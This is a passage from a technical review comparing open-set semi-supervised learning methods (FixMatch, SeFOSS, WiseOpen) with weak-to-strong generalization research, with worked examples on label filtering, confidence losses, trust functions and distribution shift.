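| UDA, rotation and the matching filter | 91.52 | 73.19 |

Rotation added 5.3 points to UDA on CIFAR-100, and the matching filter added another 3.1. The first gain may be smaller, because UDA scored 66.65% on the same task in the main comparison. Rotation training also uses the inliers, so the table doesn't show how much the outliers contributed. Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence, reporting that accuracy improved as they added more outliers to the CIFAR-10 pool, up to 40,000 scene photographs. They also suggest that natural photographs make more useful outliers than noise. Their results support this with 250 labels, but with 1,000 labels the method scored 94.1% with uniform noise and 93.3% with TinyImageNet.

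The method builds on FixMatch and beat plain FixMatch by 0.4 to 3.1 points in eight comparisons. But when Fan and colleagues ran the released code, it did worse than FixMatch in all seven of their settings.

Huang and colleagues also found that SimCLR, which OpenCoS depends on, worked much worse than rotation. They argue that this is because SimCLR pushes images of the same class apart, but the size of their network may matter more. They used a small network, and Park and colleagues found that SimCLR pretraining significantly improved results with a ResNet-50 but not with a network of that size.

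### Self-supervision with an energy score

*Improving Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning with Self-Supervision* (Wallin, Svensson and colleagues, 2023) introduces SeFOSS, which uses the unlabeled data mainly for self-supervised learning throughout training. SeFOSS trains the network so that its features for a strongly altered copy of an image, after a linear transformation, point in the same direction as its features for a weakly altered copy. This loss covers every unlabeled image but assigns no class, so it can't train the network to label an image from an unseen class, such as a truck, as a seen class, such as a horse.

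SeFOSS first trains on only the labels and the self-supervised loss. It then adds the energy score, which is low for likely inliers, and sets cutoffs from the energies of the labeled images. Suppose these energies have a median of −10 and an interquartile range (the width of their middle half) of 2. With the CIFAR-10 settings, an unlabeled image gets a pseudo-label if its energy is below −10 − 0.2 × 2 = −10.4. It counts as an outlier if its energy is above −10 + 1.3 × 2 = −7.4, and training then raises that energy until it reaches −10 + 1.9 × 2 = −6.2. Images between −10.4 and −7.4 are used only in the self-supervised loss.

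That self-supervised loss accounted for nearly all of the method's performance. On CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class and CIFAR-100 images as outliers, self-supervision alone gave 93.87% accuracy and an AUROC of 90%, while the complete method gave 93.73% and 92%. This indirectly supports the idea that outliers help through consistency between altered copies of an image, whatever its label, but no experiment tested this by removing the outliers.

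FixMatch was more accurate than SeFOSS, scoring 92.70% against 91.49% with 100 labels per class and leading by 0.3 points with 400. It was far worse at detecting outliers, with AUROCs of 66% and 69% against 90% and 92% for SeFOSS. Wallin, Svensson and colleagues report that FixMatch had the highest closed-set accuracy in nearly all their CIFAR scenarios, and they conclude that specialized open-set methods matter mainly for recognizing outliers. They did not test very small labeled sets.

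### Why outliers help in some experiments and hurt in others

Many reported gains don't measure the effect of outliers. The 12-point gain in SSB's table comes from adding confident inliers and outliers together, and OpenCoS's 41-point gain is over a baseline that had collapsed. The more informative experiments keep the inliers fixed and change only the outliers. The table lists several of these, with the change in accuracy when outliers are present.

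| Experiment | Training method | Labels per class | Outliers | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 animals | SSB | 25 | Vehicles | +3.4 |
| Wallin, Svensson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | FixMatch | 400 | CIFAR-100 | No significant drop below π = 0.4 |
| Chen, Fu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | FixMatch | 4 | CIFAR-100 | −8.8 at π = 0.5 |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-100, 50 classes | FixMatch | 25 | Other CIFAR-100 classes | −3.8 |
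| Su and colleagues, birds | FixMatch | About 30 | Other bird species | −6.0 to −8.9 |
| Park and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Linear on SimCLR | 4 | TinyImageNet | +2.8 |
| Park and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Linear on SimCLR | 4 | House numbers | −2.3 |

The number of labels probably explains part of the disagreement. The second and third rows use the same inliers, kind of outliers and method, but the loss appears with 4 labels per class and not with 400. Their outlier shares and training setups also differ somewhat, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label count. Label count can't be the whole explanation, because the first and fourth rows both have 25 labels per class and show opposite effects.

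Results also depend on when researchers measure accuracy. Park and colleagues trained FixMatch from SimCLR features on the six-animal task. With 4 labels per class, its accuracy was 75.8% at the best checkpoint but fell to 34.9% by the end of training. With 25 labels per class, it fell from 84.2% to 69.9%. A comparison based on the best checkpoint would miss most of this damage. Park and colleagues attribute it to overfitting to the outliers, but they did not run FixMatch on a pool without outliers, so wrong pseudo-labels on inliers could have caused some of it. The collapse is not inevitable, since Fan and colleagues' FixMatch reached 91.9% on the 25-label task with a smaller network trained from scratch. Wallin, Svensson and colleagues suspect that low FixMatch scores in earlier open-set papers came from changed settings, such as fewer training steps.

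Fan and colleagues think that outliers help because they resemble the known classes, but in Chen, Fu and colleagues' experiment the outliers most like the inliers did the most harm. Both could be true if an image's features and its label affect the classifier separately. A photograph of an unknown sparrow should teach a network a lot about feathers and beaks, but if the known classes include several kinds of sparrow, labeling it as one of them may shift the boundary between them. A truck labeled "horse" should disturb such boundaries less. This would explain why similar outliers helped contrastive pretraining, which uses no labels, and harmed FixMatch on birds. No experiment here has tested this explanation directly.

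*Robust Semi-supervised Learning by Wisely Leveraging Open-set Data* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WiseOpen, a method that tries to separate helpful images from harmful ones during training. It compares the gradient of each unlabeled image with the average gradient of the labeled images and keeps the images for which the squared distance is small. If the average labeled gradient is (2, 1), a horse with a gradient of (1, 1) has a squared distance of 1, and a truck with (−1, 1) has a squared distance of 9. A version that needs less computation keeps the images with low loss instead. On TinyImageNet, with 120 known classes and 50 labels per class, OpenMatch with the whole unlabeled pool beat training on labels alone, and it did better still with a selected part of the pool. But the pool also includes inliers, so the selection may have worked by removing wrongly labeled inliers.

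Repeating the oracle test would be more informative if it also varied how the outliers are labeled. One run could keep the outliers with their pseudo-labels, a second could use them only in a self-supervised loss, and a third could remove them. If the first two did equally well, any benefit over the third would come from the images rather than from incorrect pseudo-labels, such as "horse" for a truck. Repeating all three runs over several splits, with vehicles as outliers in some and close relatives of the known classes in others, would show whether the result depends on how similar the outliers are to the known classes.

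## Does this apply to a strong model trained on a weak model's labels?

It applies only in part. In weak-to-strong training, a capable model (the student) learns from the labels of a less capable one (the supervisor). The supervisor labels every input, including some that are too hard for it, much as an animal classifier gives a truck an animal label. Unlike the truck, though, a hard input usually has a correct label in the label set, and the student may be able to find it.

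### The original experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this setup to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model plays the part of the person:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained language model on correct labels for half of a dataset.
2. This supervisor labels the other half. Its predictions are the weak labels.
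3. A large pretrained model, the student, trains on the weak labels.
4. For comparison, the same large model trains on correct labels instead.

They measure success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{supervisor}}}{A_{\text{correct labels}} - A_{\text{supervisor}}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap and PGR is 0.5. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

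Burns and colleagues also tried an auxiliary confidence loss, which adds the student's own predictions to the training target. For a yes-or-no task, the loss is

$$\ell = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. The term f̂_t(x) is 1 if the student's probability exceeds a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" 0.9, the student gives it 0.3, and t is 0.5. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.9, or about 0.23, so training makes the student disagree with the supervisor slightly more. Without the extra term the target would be 0.9.

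The term f̂_t is a pseudo-label, but unlike the threshold in FixMatch, t excludes no examples. It is adjusted so that half of each batch lies above it, which keeps the two classes balanced. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For small students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

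The confidence loss helped less in later experiments. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, a 2025 paper, reports only a slight gain from it with models from the GPT-2 series. In some other 2025 experiments, described below, students trained with it were less accurate than their supervisors.

### How far the comparison goes

| Open-set pseudo-labeling | Weak-to-strong training | Does the comparison hold? |
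|---|---|---|
| Labeled images | The supervisor's training data | Partly, since the student may never see these labels |
| An image from an unseen class | An input beyond the supervisor's competence | Usually not, since the input has a correct label in the set |
| A confident wrong pseudo-label | A confident wrong weak label | Yes, both can be systematic |
| A classifier that changes its own labels | A fixed supervisor | No, unless the student's predictions also become targets |
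| The labels-only baseline | The student before it trains on weak labels | Partly, since the student's ability comes from pretraining |

The second row matters most because a chess puzzle the supervisor can't solve still has a correct label, its best move, whereas a picture of a truck has no correct label when all the classes are animals. Dropping the puzzle discards an example that could have been useful with a better label. Weak-to-strong training can also involve real unseen classes, for instance when a multiple-choice question leaves out the right answer. In that case, even a perfect student can't correct the label.

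The setup in the fourth row doesn't have the feedback loop of self-training, because the supervisor is fixed and its mistakes don't change during training. This probably limits the damage, as a fixed teacher seemed to do in Su and colleagues' bird and fungus experiments.

The student can still learn those mistakes more thoroughly as training goes on. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that PGR would have been 15 percentage points higher if training had stopped at the best point, as judged by correct test labels, instead of running to the end. The confidence loss reduced this overfitting, but it also trains the student partly on its own predictions, so a student that is wrong about some type of input could reinforce its error.

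The student copies more of the supervisor's errors when those errors are easier to learn. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple linear classifiers. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so that the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than its labels. Errors on a whole type of input are closer to the first case.

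### A supervisor that is confidently wrong

Suppose a weak model has learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative from plainly written examples. It classifies sarcastic reviews by their literal meaning, so it labels "a triumph, if you enjoy watching paint dry" positive with high confidence. The student's pool has 10,000 reviews. Some are plain, some are sarcastic, and some are subtle, implying a judgment without stating it.

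One filter keeps labels the supervisor is confident about. The other, an input-based detector, keeps reviews that resemble the supervisor's training data. The numbers below are illustrative and rest on the simplifying assumption that neither filter changes the supervisor's accuracy within a type.

| Type of review | Number | Correct weak labels | Kept by confidence cutoff | Kept by input-based detector |
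|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7,000 | 97% | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| Subtle | 2,000 | 75% | 800 | 800 |
| Sarcastic | 1,000 | 5% | 900 | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 83% | 8,000 | 7,200 |

The confidence cutoff keeps 855 wrong labels on sarcastic reviews and raises purity only from 83% to 84%. The detector keeps only 95 of those wrong labels and raises purity to 93%. But both filters discard 1,200 subtle reviews, 900 of which had correct labels.

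This example assumes that the detector works. It might not, because sarcastic reviews use much the same words as plain ones, and earlier experiments showed that detectors struggle with outliers that resemble inliers. If the detector also let through 90% of the sarcastic reviews, the set it kept would be no purer than the set kept by the confidence cutoff.

A third option is to use the student's confidence. If pretraining has taught the student to recognize sarcasm, it will disagree with the supervisor on these reviews, and its own label can replace the weak one. This can keep an example that the other filters would delete, but it fails if the student also treats sarcasm as literal.

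Burns and colleagues filtered examples by the supervisor's confidence, keeping the top 5% to 20% in each class. This helped only when the weak labels were very bad, around 60% accurate, and stopped being useful at 70% to 80% accuracy. The labels were generally well calibrated, but a supervisor can be well calibrated over a whole pool and still be confidently wrong on one type of input. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that the role of calibration in this setting is understudied.

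Losing hard inputs can hurt performance even if every remaining label is correct. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. On language tasks, including harder examples generally raised accuracy when the total number of examples stayed the same, although small models got worse once the examples were too hard for them.

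### When a student can correct its supervisor

A student can correct wrong labels if the mislabeled inputs have neighbors with correct labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) calls this "pseudo-label correction" and uses "coverage expansion" for good performance on inputs that the supervisor left unlabeled.

Neighbors might be paraphrases of the same review. If a student tends to give paraphrases the same label, it can't copy the supervisor's mistake on one of them without also getting correctly labeled neighbors wrong. For the labeled examples of one class, the theory gives the bound

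$$\mathrm{err}(f,y) \le \mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y) + \alpha\Big(1-\frac{3}{2}c\Big) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho$$

Here err(f, y) is how often the student is wrong, err(f, ỹ) is how often it disagrees with the weak labels, and α is now the fraction of weak labels that are wrong. ρ is the share of inputs that the student labels differently from at least one neighbor. The constant c measures how well the correctly and wrongly labeled examples connect. With c = 0.8, the neighbors of any group containing half of the correctly labeled examples must include more than 40% of the wrongly labeled ones. The bound requires α to be below one half and the student to fit the weak labels reasonably well.

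Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan tested the theory on film reviews with a crude supervisor. It counted the words "incredible" and "horrible", assigned the label matching the more frequent word, and left ties unlabeled. The student was a linear classifier on features from a pretrained language model.

For negative reviews, 11% of the weak labels were wrong, the student disagreed with 12% of all the weak labels, and c was 0.85. Ignoring ρ, the bound is 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.27), or about 9%. A tighter version gives 5%, and the student's actual error was 4%, well below the supervisor's. For positive reviews, 33% of the weak labels were wrong and c was only 0.50. The bound is 37%, and the student's error was 35%, slightly worse than the supervisor's. On unlabeled reviews, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, both much better than guessing. All these student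 errors come from the worst of five runs.

The theory suggests that the student can correct the supervisor's error on a sarcastic review if the review has plainly worded paraphrases, because the supervisor probably labels those correctly. If all the review's neighbors are sarcastic too, c is close to zero and the bound doesn't guarantee any correction. The theory doesn't apply to trucks, because it assumes that every input has a correct label in the set. Nobody seems to have tested this difference between sarcastic reviews and trucks.

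Other theoretical work suggests that filtering can remove useful examples. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyzes inputs that contain both an easy clue, which the supervisor uses, and a hard clue, which it misses. The easy clue lets the supervisor label these inputs correctly, and the student can then learn the hard clue from them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) calls these overlap examples and treats them as the main source of the student's improvement. A detector that rejects anything unusual might well reject these examples.

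Training for too long can undo the gain. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a student with plenty of data learns both clues quickly but may forget them as it fits the remaining wrong labels. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds a similar danger for a student that learned the hard skill in pretraining and needs only the easy one from the supervisor. More weak labels won't necessarily fix this, since *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its framework, training on weak labels does not generally converge to the correct function.

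### Choosing which weak labels to use

The most successful recent filter uses the supervisor's internal activations instead of its stated confidence. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network, the trust function, that uses the supervisor's activations at the last word of its answer to predict whether the weak label is correct. This network learns from a separate dataset with correct labels. The student then trains on the weak labels with the highest scores.

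The table gives accuracy in percent for the larger students. Within each row, all students except the untrained models trained on the same number of examples. The supervisors had between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

| Task and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Random weak labels | Most confident | Most trusted | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
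| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Choosing the most confident labels did slightly worse than choosing at random in three of the five rows. The trust function did best among the weak-label methods in all five, but its lead on mathematics was small, and on chess with OLMo2 most of the gap to training on correct labels remained.

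It also selected easier chess puzzles. To measure this effect, Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew random weak labels with the same mix of puzzle difficulty. That raised the accuracy of a Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters from 27.0% to 29.7%, but lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's from 38.1% to 35.9%. Easier puzzles therefore can't explain the larger student's gain, and may have reduced it.

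A trust function learns from examples of correct and incorrect labels, not from distance to the supervisor's training data, so it is not an open-set detector. It transferred well between question sets with the same format but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It might also fail on a new type of input that the supervisor gets wrong in an unfamiliar way.

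You can set the cutoff more safely if you can check a few labels from the student's own pool. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used such a sample and Hoeffding's inequality to look for a cutoff that would keep label errors below 10%. The cutoff they found met the target but kept only 16.1% of the pool. Open-set methods normally lack this check because their labeled examples are all inliers.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead choose each label based on the student's ability. They train the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly, using science questions with known answers from the ARC dataset. The method keeps every example in the training set. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, the student's own answer becomes the label. Otherwise the method uses the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

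The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a student with 14 billion parameters. SciQ has science questions, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA has questions that need common sense.

| Task | Supervisor model | Supervisor | Weak labels | Confidence loss | Selective method | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
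| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

The selective method was best in every row, but some of the gain comes from the extra training on ARC. With the Qwen supervisor, a student that had this training but used every weak label scored 90.0%, 82.6% and 82.3% on the three tasks. Changing the labels therefore added only 0.6 to 1.6 points. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, the student trained with the confidence loss scored 2.7 points below its supervisor.

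The student's estimate of its own ability is also least reliable on unfamiliar tasks. After training on ARC, its AUROC for separating questions it could answer from those it couldn't was 89% on SciQ but no better than chance (48%) on GSM8K, a set of math problems. Training on GSM8K itself raised the GSM8K figure only to 69%.

### When the supervisor's training data differ

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the open-set problem by training the supervisor on one kind of data and the student on another. In one experiment, the supervisor learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs and then labeled distorted ones for the student. The student was less accurate than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion.

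The experiments also used natural changes, such as photographs of wildlife from new camera locations, tissue samples from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the student was a much stronger pretrained network. The paper's method, RAVEN, trains the student on a weighted combination of several supervisors and learns the weights during training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

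| Data | Supervisor | Weak labels | Confidence loss | RAVEN, three supervisors | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, new locations | 43.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue, new hospitals | 66.9 | 67.8 | 68.9 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite, new period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet, no change | 54.9 | 66.8 | 68.3 | 67.9 | 74.5 |

The student recovered about 61% of the gap from weak labels alone when the data didn't change, but almost nothing when it did. RAVEN did better, but still recovered only about 16% on average. A 14-billion-parameter language model recovered about half of the gap on product reviews by unfamiliar customers, so the loss isn't inevitable.

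RAVEN gives each supervisor one weight for the whole dataset, so it can't reject a particular type of input. Before learning the weights, it trains the student only on examples where all the supervisors agree. Jeon and colleagues report that this filter alone gave an average accuracy of 50.1% on the three changed datasets, compared with 49.8% for training on everything. Supervisors with the same training data may make the same confident mistakes.

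An input-based detector could do badly on these datasets for a different reason. If it is sensitive to the new camera locations, it might reject nearly every wildlife photograph, even though most of them belong to known classes. That would cause the same collapse that wrongly rejected inliers cause in open-set training, but here the rejections would happen because the whole pool is unfamiliar.

None of these experiments applies an open-set detector to the student's training data, and published tests of this are hard to find. Any claim that a detector would help in weak-to-strong training is therefore an inference from image classification. Researchers could test this directly by removing one type of input from the supervisor's training data and including it in the student's. They could then compare filters based on supervisor confidence, student confidence and distance from the supervisor's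 data, with each filter keeping the same number of examples. They would need to report accuracy on the missing type separately and run the test twice, once with inputs whose correct label is in the label set and once with inputs that have no correct label there.
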